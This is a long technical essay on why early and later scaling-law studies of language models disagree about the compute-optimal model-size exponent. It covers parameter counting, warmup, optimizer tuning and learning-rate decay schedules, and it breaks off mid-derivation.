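The last fix concerns the batch size. Until then, every model had trained with batches of 2^19 tokens, a peak learning rate of 0.003 and a beta-2 of 0.95. At the smallest budget, the best run used about 180 million tokens, which allowed only about 340 optimizer updates. Kaplan and colleagues had tried to correct for the waste caused by such large batches with a formula.

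Porian and colleagues instead retrained the models with better settings. They took the idea from DeepSeek, which had fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate as functions of compute. For models from 5 to 108 million parameters, with a check at 220 million, they tried combinations of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and three values of beta-2. The search took 642 runs, each using 20 tokens per parameter.

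Both settings followed clear trends. The best batch size grew roughly as N^0.7 and the best learning rate fell as N^−0.36. In practice the changes were large at the small end:

| Model | Learning rate before → after | Batch before → after (sequences of 2,048 tokens) | Updates in a run of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters | 0.003 → 0.013 | 256 → 20 | 200 → 2,500 |
| 901 million parameters | 0.003 → 0.0024 | 256 → 640 | 34,000 → 14,000 |

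The old settings were close to right for large models and badly wrong for small ones, so fixing them mostly helps small models.

The team trained the 901-million-parameter model with the predicted settings and with twelve other combinations to check that the trends held beyond the models they had tuned. The predicted settings gave the lowest loss, 2.943 nats. Halving the learning rate raised the loss by 0.004, barely more than measurement noise, and quadrupling the rate raised the loss by 0.048.

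### Why small batches need a higher beta-2

At first, Porian and colleagues left beta-2 at 0.95, and the small batches did badly because of how Adam scales its updates. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, and beta-2 sets how quickly older gradients fade from that average. A gradient loses half its influence after about 13 updates at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and about 690 at 0.999.

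A small batch gives a noisy gradient, and an average over only a dozen noisy gradients is still noisy, so the optimizer takes steps of the wrong size. A higher beta-2 reduces the noise by averaging over more updates. When the team refitted their trends using only the runs with a beta-2 of 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models and the clean pattern no longer held. A researcher who had tuned only the learning rate and batch size would have concluded that small models need fairly large batches.

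Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, turned this into a rule: keep the memory of the average constant in tokens instead of updates. If the batch changes from B to B*, beta-2 should change to

new beta-2 = (old beta-2)^(B*/B)

Reducing the batch from 256 sequences to 20 raises the equivalent value of Adam's β2 from 0.95 to about 0.996. Porian and colleagues tried only 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 and used 0.99 for the smaller batch, so they moved in the right direction but chose from a coarse set of options.

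The rule also casts doubt on one of the reproduction's secondary findings, that each model had a best batch size below which the loss got worse again. That finding contradicts the usual view that any batch below the critical size works about equally well, and the researchers suspected that beta-2 needed more tuning. Experiments by Marek and colleagues support that suspicion. They trained a 30-million-parameter model with batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences, tuned the optimizer for each, and got the best results from the smallest batches. They also reran an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, and the difference disappeared once they rescaled beta-2.

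So the N^0.7 rule for batch size probably results partly from the choice of beta-2 values. This matters less for the size exponent, because estimating it only requires every model to train close to its best. If small batches all work about equally well, the exact choice among them is not important.

### How much does each repair explain?

On RefinedWeb the exponent fell by 0.338 in total. Counting the head accounts for 0.129 of that (38%), the shorter warmup for 0.104 (31%) and tuning for 0.105 (31%). The tuning figure is the difference between the tuned runs and the shorter-warmup runs, because the tuned runs dropped the matched decay. On OpenWebText2 the shares are about 48%, 28% and 25%, so the choice of text alone changes the share from counting the head by ten points.

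These percentages may also depend on the order of the repairs, which were cumulative. Both the long warmup and the large batch hurt short runs of small models, so repairing one could change the share attributed to the other.

In the one check available, tuning had nearly the same effect whether it came first or last. In an appendix, Porian and colleagues went back to the 2020 parameter count and the long warmup but kept the tuned batch sizes, learning rates and beta-2, which gave an exponent of 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes last, or 35% and 31% of the gap.

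Once tuning is done, counting and warmup together explain the remaining 0.22, but the paper doesn't show how much each contributes. The three repairs can be combined in eight ways, and the paper reports exponents for five of them. It has no result for the short warmup on its own, or for tuning together with just one of the other repairs.

The 0.717 result also supports the 2020 team's batch-size correction, because it comes from an experiment with suitable batches and nearly matches their corrected figure of 0.73. In a 2020 follow-up that covered several kinds of data besides text, Henighan, Kaplan and others tuned their smaller models but kept the long warmup and left out the head. According to Porian and colleagues, the follow-up's results also roughly agree with 0.73.

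If you start from the better-known figure of 0.73, nearly all of the gap to 0.50 comes from the head and the warmup, and the batch size plays no part.

The errors were also hard to notice in 2020 because, as Porian and colleagues found, they nearly cancel in the curve of best loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the loss at a given compute budget higher than it should have been, while leaving out the head made the budget look smaller than it was. The curve is therefore almost the same in the first and last versions of the experiment, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the recommended model sizes were far off.

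### Did the tuning favour the 2022 answer?

The most serious objection concerns the last step. Porian and colleagues tuned each model on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the 2022 rule of thumb. Settings chosen this way may work better for runs of that length than for shorter or longer ones. If so, the experiment would be biased towards a constant number of tokens per parameter, and an exponent of 0.5. The best ratio did come out nearly constant, at 14 to 16.

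The team raised this objection and gave two replies. The first is that the old, untuned settings already suited small models trained on many tokens per parameter, because those runs had enough updates, so tuning for them should gain little.

The second is an estimate of the effect of perfect tuning. Using the training loss partway through the runs in their search, they worked out the best settings for each model size at each ratio from 2 to 20 tokens per parameter. They then subtracted the estimated penalty for imperfect settings from their measured losses and fitted the law again. For models above 15 million parameters and ratios above 10, the penalty was under 0.01 nats. The exponent moved away from the 2020 value by less than 0.032. Without the two smallest budgets, it went from 0.489 to 0.500.

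This answers most, but not all, of the objection. The runs in the search stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, so the team had no data on tuning for longer runs. For ratios between 20 and 30, they assumed that the penalty mirrored the penalty below 20. If small models do better with much more text than that, the team could not have found it with this check.

A smaller flaw is that software problems may have repeated some text up to 10 times in the search and up to 4 times in some of the larger OpenWebText2 runs. The team expects little effect, since the models in the search were too small to memorize much, and it verified that the main RefinedWeb runs had no repetition.

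If the number of training tokens D is always 20 times the number of parameters N, tuning can't show whether the best batch size depends on model size or on the length of the run. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, separated the two by training models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 6 to 300 billion tokens. They found that the best batch size grows as N^0.145 × D^0.46, so it depends mostly on the length of the run. The best learning rate scales as N^−0.417 × D^0.086, so it depends mostly on model size.

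These formulas agree fairly well with those of Porian and colleagues where they can be compared, although they look quite different. If D grows in proportion to N, the exponents for N and D add up, so the batch size grows as N^0.61 and the learning rate falls as N^−0.33. The corresponding exponents from Porian and colleagues are 0.70 and −0.36. The two studies share an author, Jenia Jitsev, but use different data, model designs and schedules.

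The older formulas can fail away from the 20-to-1 line. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which proposes rival formulas, reports that where there were few tokens per parameter, Porian and colleagues' formulas gave unreasonable batch sizes and learning rates and made training unstable. Every IsoFLOP curve includes some models far from the line, which probably trained with unsuitable settings. This makes the curve too steep on both sides of its lowest point. It biases the exponent only if the lowest point also moves, and the team estimates that it moves very little.

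### Does the result hold for larger models?

The largest budget in the experiment was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, about the scale of the 2020 study but less than a hundredth of the largest budget in the 2022 study. Porian and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that every fault they found should shrink as models grow, because the head becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss depends less on the exact optimizer settings. This is consistent with the 2022 results, since most of the models in that study were large enough that these problems did little harm.

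In one larger run, the team trained the 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, three times the largest budget they had used to fit their curve, and its loss lay on that curve.

They also report that, at Chinchilla's compute budget, their law predicts a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. I don't think that match is strong evidence for the law.

Chinchilla used about 23,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment. The exponents from the two datasets differ by 0.02, which changes the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute by about 20%.

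In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied why small models make scaling laws hard to fit. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of optimizer settings for each size, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Good settings are also rarer for small models. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

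This supports the tuning step and gives a way to judge it. Porian and colleagues ran about 100 combinations for each model size they tuned, which is enough for a law to become visible but too few for it to become accurate.

Lourie and colleagues disagree about the head. They tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law. But they tested how well a law predicts the loss of larger models, while Porian and colleagues looked for the best model size at each budget. Loss changes so little around the best size that a law can predict loss well and still get the best size wrong.

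The evidence on tuning is also mixed. When Li and colleagues fitted the three-term formula to models they trained for their survey, they got a very similar law whether they used the runs from every learning rate or only the best ones.

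## How much of the gap can parameter counting explain by itself?

Parameter counting can explain most of the gap, and perhaps all of it, if you start from the batch-corrected 2020 exponent of 0.73. If you start from the raw 0.88, it explains between 38% and 48%. Pearce and Song reached the first estimate mostly with algebra, and Porian and colleagues reached the second by training models. Both groups agree on how the error arises.

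### What goes into the count

A transformer has a vocabulary-sized table at each end. The input table holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and the model only looks up the right row, which takes almost no arithmetic. The output head uses all its weights for every token the model processes, so each one takes as much compute as a weight in the layers. Some models use the same table for both, which is called tying the weights.

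Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of N because that gave a cleaner trend across models of different depths. Porian and colleagues suspect that tied weights then led Kaplan's team to drop the head's compute as well. Kaplan's 2020 paper lists the head's compute in its table of operations but leaves it out of the total at the bottom.

Researchers have used several conventions since. This is what each study includes when it estimates compute (the rows on Hoffmann and colleagues follow the reading in Porian and colleagues):

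| Study | Layers | Head | Input table | Attention arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss curves and IsoFLOP curves | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pearce and Song | yes | yes | shared with the head | no |
| Porian and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lourie and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |

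The last column gives the arithmetic used to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context, a step that has no weights of its own.

A counting error doesn't change the exponent if it is the same factor for every model, because it moves every point on a logarithmic plot by the same distance. Leaving out attention is nearly that kind of error. Including it raises the compute estimate by 10% to 21% across the 16 models that Porian and colleagues trained, and their exponents barely change.

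The 2020 count leaves out the head, which matters much more for small models than for large ones. The smallest model has 3 layers and a width of 96, with 0.33 million weights in the layers and 4.84 million in the head, so the 2020 count misses 94% of its 5.17 million weights. The largest has 30 layers and a width of 1,504, and the 2020 count includes 826 million of its 902 million weights, missing about 8%. The head's share shrinks as models grow because the weights in the layers grow roughly as 12 × depth × width², while the head grows only as vocabulary × width.

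### Why a miscount makes the line steeper

The 2020 count overestimates how much more text a smaller model can process with the same compute. In the reproduction, the second-smallest model actually uses 1.45 times as much compute per token as the smallest, so the smallest should get 1.45 times as many tokens for the same total compute. By the 2020 count, the second-smallest model is 3.2 times larger (1.05 million parameters against 0.33 million), so the smallest gets 3.2 times as many tokens. For the two largest models, the 2020 count is nearly right, giving a factor of 1.51 when the correct one is 1.47.

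Small models therefore receive a lot of uncounted compute when the budget is small, and almost none when it is large. As a result, they come out best in more small-budget comparisons than they should, and the best model's size is also plotted too low. Both errors lower the left end of the line and leave the right end where it was.

### From a power law to a curve

Pearce and Song calculated how large this effect should be. In what follows, n is the number of weights in the layers, N is the total number of weights, and c = 6nD is the compute by the 2020 count.

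First, they needed to relate n to N. If a developer keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed at r, the layers hold n = (12/r) × width³ weights, so the width grows as the cube root of n. The embedding table grows in proportion to the width, which gives

N = n + ω × n^(1/3)

where ω is the number of entries in the table (vocabulary, plus any learned positions) times (r/12)^(1/3). Fitting this to the list of models in the 2022 study, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, gave ω ≈ 47,500. They also let the fit choose the power, and it came out at 0.34, close to one third.

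Next, they put this into the three-term loss formula:

L = E + A/(n + ωn^(1/3))^α + B × (6n/c)^β

Only the size term changes. The data term needs no correction because the number of tokens is the same under either count.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the compute at which a given n is the best size:

c = 6n × [ (βB/αA) × (n + ωn^(1/3))^(1+α) / (n + (ω/3)n^(1/3)) ]^(1/β)

If ω is zero, this becomes a power law with the familiar exponent β/(α+β). Otherwise, the sums inside the brackets are no longer single powers of n, so the best size follows a curve on logarithmic axes. The slope of that curve has a simple form at the two ends.

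When n is very small, nearly all the weights are in the embedding table, so the true size grows only as the cube root of n. The size penalty then falls as n^(−α/3) instead of n^(−α), and the slope is β/(β + α/3), or 0.76 with the constants from Epoch AI's refit (α = 0.348, β = 0.366). When n is very large, the table is negligible and the slope is β/(α + β), or 0.51 with the same constants.

Between the two ends, the slope rises well above both. These values come from putting model sizes into the formula:

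| Weights in the layers | Share of all weights in the table | Local size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 2 million | 75% | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The bump appears because extra layer weights become steadily more worthwhile as the layers outgrow the table. While the table dominates, making the layers eight times larger only doubles the model's true size. Once the layers dominate, the same change makes the model almost eight times larger. During this transition, the best n grows almost as fast as compute.

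ω is based on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 2020 models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 learned positions, which would make ω about 77,000. That would shift the whole curve towards models about twice as large without changing the slopes at its ends.

### Simulating the 2020 study

The 2020 team fitted one straight line to this kind of curve, so their slope would have depended on the sizes they covered. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion layer weights, the range of the 2020 study. They used the formula to draw each model's loss curve, found the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted a line to the best sizes. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original 2022 ones. The same constants give 0.51 and 0.46 when all weights count, so counting only layer weights adds 0.27 or 0.28.

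The result holds without the smallest networks. The 2020 fits of loss against compute excluded one-layer networks, and a two-layer network of width 128 already has about 400,000 layer weights. From that size up to 1.5 billion, the formula's average slope is still about 0.72.

This simulation involved no model training; it assumes the 2022 formula is true and extends it from models of at least 44 million parameters down to networks with fewer than 1,000 weights in their layers. It can therefore show that the two laws are compatible, but not that parameter counting raised the slope in 2020, because other faults could also have done so.

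If the simulation is right, the 2020 exponent described small models fairly well in the units Kaplan and colleagues used. It was wrong for models with more than 100 billion parameters, where the formula gives 0.51 to 0.52 under either way of counting parameters.

Pearce and Song also checked how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The 2020 paper gave an exponent of 0.057, against 0.155 to 0.178 from the 2022 data. The exponents differ partly because the 2020 fit had no term for irreducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted the 2020 form to the simulated curves, they got 0.066 to 0.069, much closer to the 2020 paper's value.

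However, that comparison mixes raw and batch-corrected figures. The 0.057 for the loss is raw, measured at a fixed batch size, while the 0.73 for the size exponent is batch-corrected. The corrected figure for the loss is 0.050, so the match for the loss is looser than it looks.

### Five very small models

Pearce and Song then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Each run lasted 4,000 or 8,000 updates of 65,536 tokens, with a context of only 16 tokens. They chose the best of four learning rates for each model and used no decay.

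The same runs gave a size exponent of 0.49 with all the weights counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out of both size and compute. Since only the counting changed, this is the clearest evidence that counting alone can produce a 2020-style exponent.

The evidence also comes from the far end of the curve, where by their own formula the table holds nearly 90% of the weights in the largest of these models and over 99% in the smallest. The formula predicts a slope of roughly 0.8 there, so 0.74 is close but doesn't confirm it precisely. Five sizes are few for fitting a line, and the exponents have no error bars. Porian and colleagues also point out that the compute was about a thousand times smaller than in the 2020 study.

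### Four ways to train them

The same small models gave Pearce and Song a way to test the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. They repeated the experiment under four training schemes, counting all the parameters each time:

| Scheme | Size exponent |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.001 for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best learning rate, one run per model with a single cosine decay | 0.46 |
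| Best learning rate, six runs per model, each with its own cosine decay | 0.49 |

The third scheme stands in for the 2020 method and the fourth for the 2022 one. The exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49 from the third to the fourth, but it should have fallen if the schedule hypothesis were right. A change of 0.03 on five models is probably noise, so the decay schedule seems to have made no clear difference here.

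The first row shows a larger effect, with a single learning rate for all sizes raising the exponent by 0.09. That rate, 0.001, was the lowest of the four they tried and far below the 0.013 that Porian and colleagues later chose for a 5-million-parameter model. A learning rate that is too low for small models hurts them more than larger ones, which is the same kind of fault as the untuned settings in the larger reproduction.

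None of the four schemes varied the warmup, so this test can't show how much the long warmup in the 2020 runs affected the results. Pearce and Song list warmup, data, tokenizers and position embeddings among the remaining differences between the two studies, and expect all of them to matter less than parameter counting.

### Two attributions side by side

The table compares how far each factor moved the exponent in the two studies:

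| | Pearce and Song | Porian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 figure they set out to explain | 0.73, batch corrected | 0.88, raw |
| Evidence | algebra, simulation, five models up to 4.6 million parameters | over 900 runs, models up to 901 million |
| Counting | 0.27 to 0.28 simulated, 0.25 in trained models | 0.13 on RefinedWeb, 0.165 on OpenWebText2 |
| Warmup | not tested | 0.10 |
| Optimizer tuning | 0.09 (learning rate only) | 0.09 to 0.105 |
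| Learning-rate decay | no clear effect | 0.03 |

The two papers agree on more than their headline results suggest. Both find that leaving out the head's compute is the largest single cause of the gap, that a constant learning rate is enough to recover an exponent near 0.5, and that small models need their own learning rates. Pearce and Song call Porian and colleagues' findings complementary to their own, and Porian and colleagues say that Pearce and Song's smaller study independently supports part of theirs.

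The two papers disagree mainly about the size of the counting effect, which is nearly twice as large in one as in the other. Some of that difference comes from the starting point, because the 2020 batch-size correction had already removed about 0.15 from the raw exponent.

The starting point doesn't fully explain the difference, though. In the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues, parameter counting and warmup together changed the exponent by 0.22, and Pearce and Song attribute a larger change to counting alone.

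Differences in model size don't explain this. The best models in the reproduction ranged from about 12 million to 530 million parameters, with a vocabulary of 50,432. For that range, the Pearce and Song formula predicts an exponent of about 0.76 from parameter counting alone, even with a perfect warmup. The formula seems to overshoot slightly, and it leaves none of the gap for the warmup to explain.

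The effects probably overlap, because each further fault can raise the exponent less as the exponent approaches 1. The 0.13 effect of parameter counting on RefinedWeb comes from a recipe that still had a long warmup and badly tuned small models, and counting could well have a larger effect in a recipe without those faults. A reasonable range for its effect on RefinedWeb is therefore 0.13 to 0.22, or about 60% to 100% of the gap that remains after the batch-size correction.

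Refitting the line to the tuned short-warmup runs, with their sizes and compute recomputed by the 2020 count, would settle the question. This combination is untested, but the analysis needs no new training, and Porian and colleagues have released their data.

### What later papers made of it

Later authors often credit both papers with the counting explanation alone. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues write in *Gemstones* that both attribute most of the discrepancy to leaving out embedding parameters. That is accurate for Pearce and Song, but counting explained less than half of the drop that Porian and colleagues measured. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also cites the two papers together when it reports that including or excluding embeddings reproduces the discrepancy in two-layer transformers. Counting matters unusually much in those models because they get wider without getting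 deeper, so the embedding table's share of the parameters shrinks more slowly than the cube-root formula assumes.

The *Gemstones* models are a better guide to larger sizes. McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters and fitted the law with and without embeddings in the parameter count. A line fitted to the best models at each budget gave an exponent of 0.458 with embeddings and 0.569 without. The three-term formula gave 0.697 with embeddings and 0.714 without. Excluding embeddings raised the exponent by 0.11 in the first fit and only 0.02 in the second, while switching from the line to the three-term formula raised it by 0.24 with embeddings included.

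*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the Pearce and Song formula to convert points from the 2020 laws to total parameters and total compute, then fits the exponents again. This makes it easier to compare old results with new ones, but it corrects only for how parameters were counted. Any effect of the long warmup or the large batches remains in the converted law.

Pearce and Song recommend that future studies report total parameters, partly because embedding tables store real information about language. Later evidence is mixed. *Predictable Scale* found that laws with and without embeddings gave similar predictions near the models used to fit them, but at a larger model the version with embeddings was clearly worse, with an error of 0.029. It concludes that embeddings should be left out. Li and colleagues refitted the reproduction's data with embeddings excluded from N and got substantially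 different laws, and the differences grew at larger scales.

These results concern which parameter count N best predicts the loss, whereas the 2020 error was mainly in the compute estimate C. N can include or exclude the input embedding table, because the table has weights but uses almost no arithmetic. C must include the output head's arithmetic either way.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate parameter counting because each token passes through only some of the weights. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore separates total parameters from active ones, and includes the input embedding table and the output head in both counts. Two papers that report an exponent for "parameters" can differ on whether they count all experts or only the active ones, as well as on whether they count the embeddings.

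## What does learning-rate decay do to the loss, and can it ever change the exponent?

Learning-rate decay lowers the loss a good deal but barely changes the exponent, which describes how the best model size grows with compute. The exponent depends on where each IsoFLOP curve has its lowest point, and decay mostly moves the whole curve down. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, matching the decay to each run clearly lowered the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but only took the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

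The shorter warmup and the tuned optimizer had the opposite pattern, saving a lot at the smallest budgets and very little at the largest. Decay therefore matters to a developer planning one large model, while warmup and batch size matter more to a researcher estimating the exponent from small models.

### How much loss does decay save?

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give a direct comparison. Working at the chip company Cerebras Systems, they trained a model with 610 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens. They tried six schedules with six peak learning rates each. These are the best results:

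| Schedule after warmup | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.711 |
| Falling with the inverse square root of the step number | 2.665 |
| Linear decay to a tenth of the peak | 2.591 |
| Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak | 2.590 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 2.574 |
| Linear decay to zero | 2.571 |

A constant learning rate gives a loss 0.12 nats higher than cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate, the schedule Hoffmann and colleagues used. By their fitted formula, a model would need roughly twice as much training text to make up that difference. The four schedules with a proper final decay give losses within 0.02 nats of each other.

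The constant schedule also did best with a peak rate about an eighth of the best peak rate for linear decay to zero. A single rate has to work both early in training, when large steps help, and late in training, when they hurt.

### Why does a falling rate help?

The optimizer estimates each update from one batch of text, so the update points only roughly in the right direction. Bergsma and colleagues start from a standard result for a simpler case, plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. With a constant learning rate η, the expected gap to the lowest possible loss after t steps is at most

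(1 − ημ)^t × d² + ησ²

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, μ measures how curved the bowl is, and σ² is the noise in the gradients. A high rate quickly wipes out the effect of the starting point. But the noise term ησ² doesn't shrink as training goes on, and only a lower rate or larger batches can reduce it. A schedule that starts high and ends low therefore reduces both terms.

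Bergsma and colleagues find an effect in AdamW similar to the one in plain gradient descent. AdamW's weight decay, which is separate from learning-rate decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the final weights are a weighted average of all past updates. At a constant learning rate η, the average reaches back about 1/(η × weight decay) steps, or 5,000 steps for a rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the rate falls, late updates count for less and earlier ones keep more of their influence, so the average covers more updates and more of the noise cancels out.

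In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights from nearby steps of a constant-rate run. This closed much of the gap to a decayed run, which also suggests that decay helps by averaging out noise. Some of the gap remained, so noise averaging may not explain all of decay's benefit.

### What does matched decay cost?

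Matching a cosine schedule to the training budget requires a separate run for each budget. Porian and colleagues used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs for an experiment with one run per model and 2.99 × 10^20 for one with matched cosine schedules.

The factor of two arises because their budgets double each time. If the longest run takes 1 unit of compute, separate runs at the smaller budgets take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to almost one more unit. Matched decay would need relatively more compute if the budgets were closer together.

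Skipping cosine decay saved more compute than the researchers used to tune the optimizer, which took 2.04 × 10^20 FLOPs. In hindsight, they say, a search over models of up to 57 million parameters would have found similar settings with 1.44 × 10^19 FLOPs.

Hägele and colleagues offer a way to get decayed losses without most of the extra compute. They hold the learning rate constant after warmup and lower it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. This schedule is also called warmup-stable-decay, and it was used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, among others. Since the rate before the cooldown doesn't depend on when training will end, a researcher can do one long run, save copies of the model along the way and start a cooldown from any of them.

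For a 210-million-parameter model, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine run almost exactly. Longer cooldowns helped little more. In a 200,000-step run, a cooldown of only 5% nearly matched cosine decay when the learning rate fell steeply at first and then more gently.

Hägele and colleagues estimated how much compute this would have saved in the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, assuming that study trained every model size at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate cosine runs would then use 70 tokens per parameter in total. One constant-rate run up to 22.5 tokens per parameter, plus four cooldowns that each take 10% of the corresponding run's length, would use 29.5. That is 42% of the original compute, or 2.36 × 10^23 FLOPs instead of 5.59 × 10^23.

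They also tested the method in a small scaling study, with models of 33 to 360 million parameters, each trained at three run lengths. Nearly every model finished with the same loss as its counterpart trained with a cosine schedule. If that holds at every point of an IsoFLOP curve, the curve's minimum stays in the same place, and the study gives the same exponent with less compute.

### Should the rate fall to zero?

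Most language-model developers have ended their cosine decay at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues argue for linear decay to zero, but the benefit depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. For a model with 111 million parameters, decay to zero did worse than decay to a tenth at every peak rate when trained on 2 tokens per parameter. It did better at 20 tokens per parameter, and at 200 its loss was 1.6% lower.

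Decaying the learning rate to zero can save a lot of compute when small models are trained for a long time. A 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 training tokens per parameter and decay to zero than with 200 and decay to a tenth of the peak rate, using 60% less compute.

Researchers agree more about the final learning rate than about the shape of the schedule. At 80 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues got a loss 0.84% lower with linear decay than with the best constant-then-cooldown run. But *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* reports a computer search for the best schedule for a 400-million-parameter model, which found a long constant phase followed by a decay to less than a twentieth of the peak rate. This schedule gave a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than cosine decay.

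A lower loss doesn't always mean better benchmark scores. Hägele and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and its average benchmark score was 45.88 with cosine decay to zero and 46.26 with decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate. The difference is small, and Bergsma and colleagues report that their own gains did carry over to benchmarks.

Decaying the learning rate to zero should lower the best model size on an IsoFLOP curve a little, because the small models on the curve get the most tokens per parameter and so benefit more. Two studies that both report "cosine decay" can therefore get slightly different best sizes if one stops at a tenth of the peak learning rate and the other at zero.

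### When would missing decay change the exponent?

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the 2020 result requires that short runs be handicapped most and longer runs progressively less. A constant learning rate does roughly the opposite, because the gain from decay grows with the length of the run.

Under their loss formula, such a growing handicap makes extra text look less useful than it is. This hardly matters at a small budget, where extra text still brings large gains. At a large budget the gains are smaller, and the handicap cancels a bigger share of them. The apparent best choice therefore shifts towards larger models trained on less text, and the fitted exponent comes out too high.

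Suppose the handicap grows by 0.05 nats with each tenfold increase in tokens. For runs of around 10 billion tokens, the formula then gives an exponent about 0.03 higher than it would with proper decay, which matches the size and direction of the difference Porian and colleagues measured. The 0.05 is an assumption, but the gap of 0.12 nats at 12 billion tokens in the 610-million-parameter runs above makes it plausible. The calculation also assumes the handicap depends only on the length of the run.

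Under the same assumption, the effect is much larger for long runs. At a trillion tokens, the exponent would be about 0.14 too high, because the formula leaves so little to gain from extra text at that point. The finding that decay barely matters for the exponent comes from runs of at most 10 billion tokens, so it may not hold for the runs developers care about if the handicap keeps growing.

### Formulas that include the schedule

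The multi-power law brings the schedule into the formula and predicts the loss at every step t after warmup:

L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^(−p) − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of all learning rates up to step t, including warmup, and replaces the number of tokens in the usual formula. L₀, A and p are constants to fit. R(t) is the extra reduction in loss from decay. Each time the rate drops, R gradually grows by an amount roughly proportional to the drop. In one experiment, the researchers cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 at step 8,000, and the benefit grew from zero to about 0.09 nats before levelling off.

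After fitting two or three runs per model, the team could predict the loss curves of schedules outside the fit, with an average error of 0.004 to 0.005 nats for models of 25 to 400 million parameters. This is accurate enough to choose between schedules. But the formula has no term for model size, and the team fitted its constants separately for each size, so it doesn't directly give the size exponent. A researcher could fit it to a range of model sizes and then compute the best size under any schedule. This would take little compute and would test whether the schedule changes the exponent.

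*Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents Opt-Laws, a formula that predicts the final loss from 15 terms, built mainly from model size, the length of the run, the sum of the learning rates and how abruptly the rate changes. Opt-Laws picked one of the two best settings in 94% of its tests. A Chinchilla-style formula did so in 3%, although it explained 98.8% of the variation in loss across the same runs. Model size and the amount of training text account for nearly all of that variation, and the schedule matters for the rest.

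Their evidence on the exponent comes from comparing linear decay, cosine decay and a constant rate followed by linear decay in mixture-of-experts models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion total parameters. With 3 billion training tokens, the three schedules gave visibly different losses. The differences shrank as the number of tokens grew, but more slowly for the larger model. At 10 billion tokens, the losses under linear and cosine decay had almost converged for the small model but still differed for the large one.

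A result like this could change an exponent, because the choice of schedule affects large and small models differently. However, 10 billion tokens is about 20 tokens per parameter for the small model and 2.5 for the large one, so the large model has far too little text for its size. On an IsoFLOP curve it would sit well to the right of the minimum, where a change in schedule alters the slope of the curve more than the location of the minimum.

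The result is compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that the benefit of decay to zero grows with more text, because all three schedules that Xie and colleagues compared fall to zero. In long runs, the shape of the decay seems to matter less and the final learning rate more.

### A theory in which the schedule changes the exponent

The strongest case for schedules is theoretical. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, studied a problem simple enough to solve, in which a model predicts a number by adding up fixed features with adjustable weights. They assume that:

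- the features get less important in a regular way, with the variance of the j-th feature falling as j^(−q), where q is above 1;
- a model of size M uses M of the features, and what it misses costs it M^(−sq) in loss, where a smaller s means a harder task;
- training makes one pass over noisy data with plain gradient descent and a fixed batch size;
- compute is M × D, the model size times the number of examples.

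For a constant learning rate, they prove that the loss above the unavoidable minimum behaves like

M^(−sq) + (γD)^(−s) + γσ²

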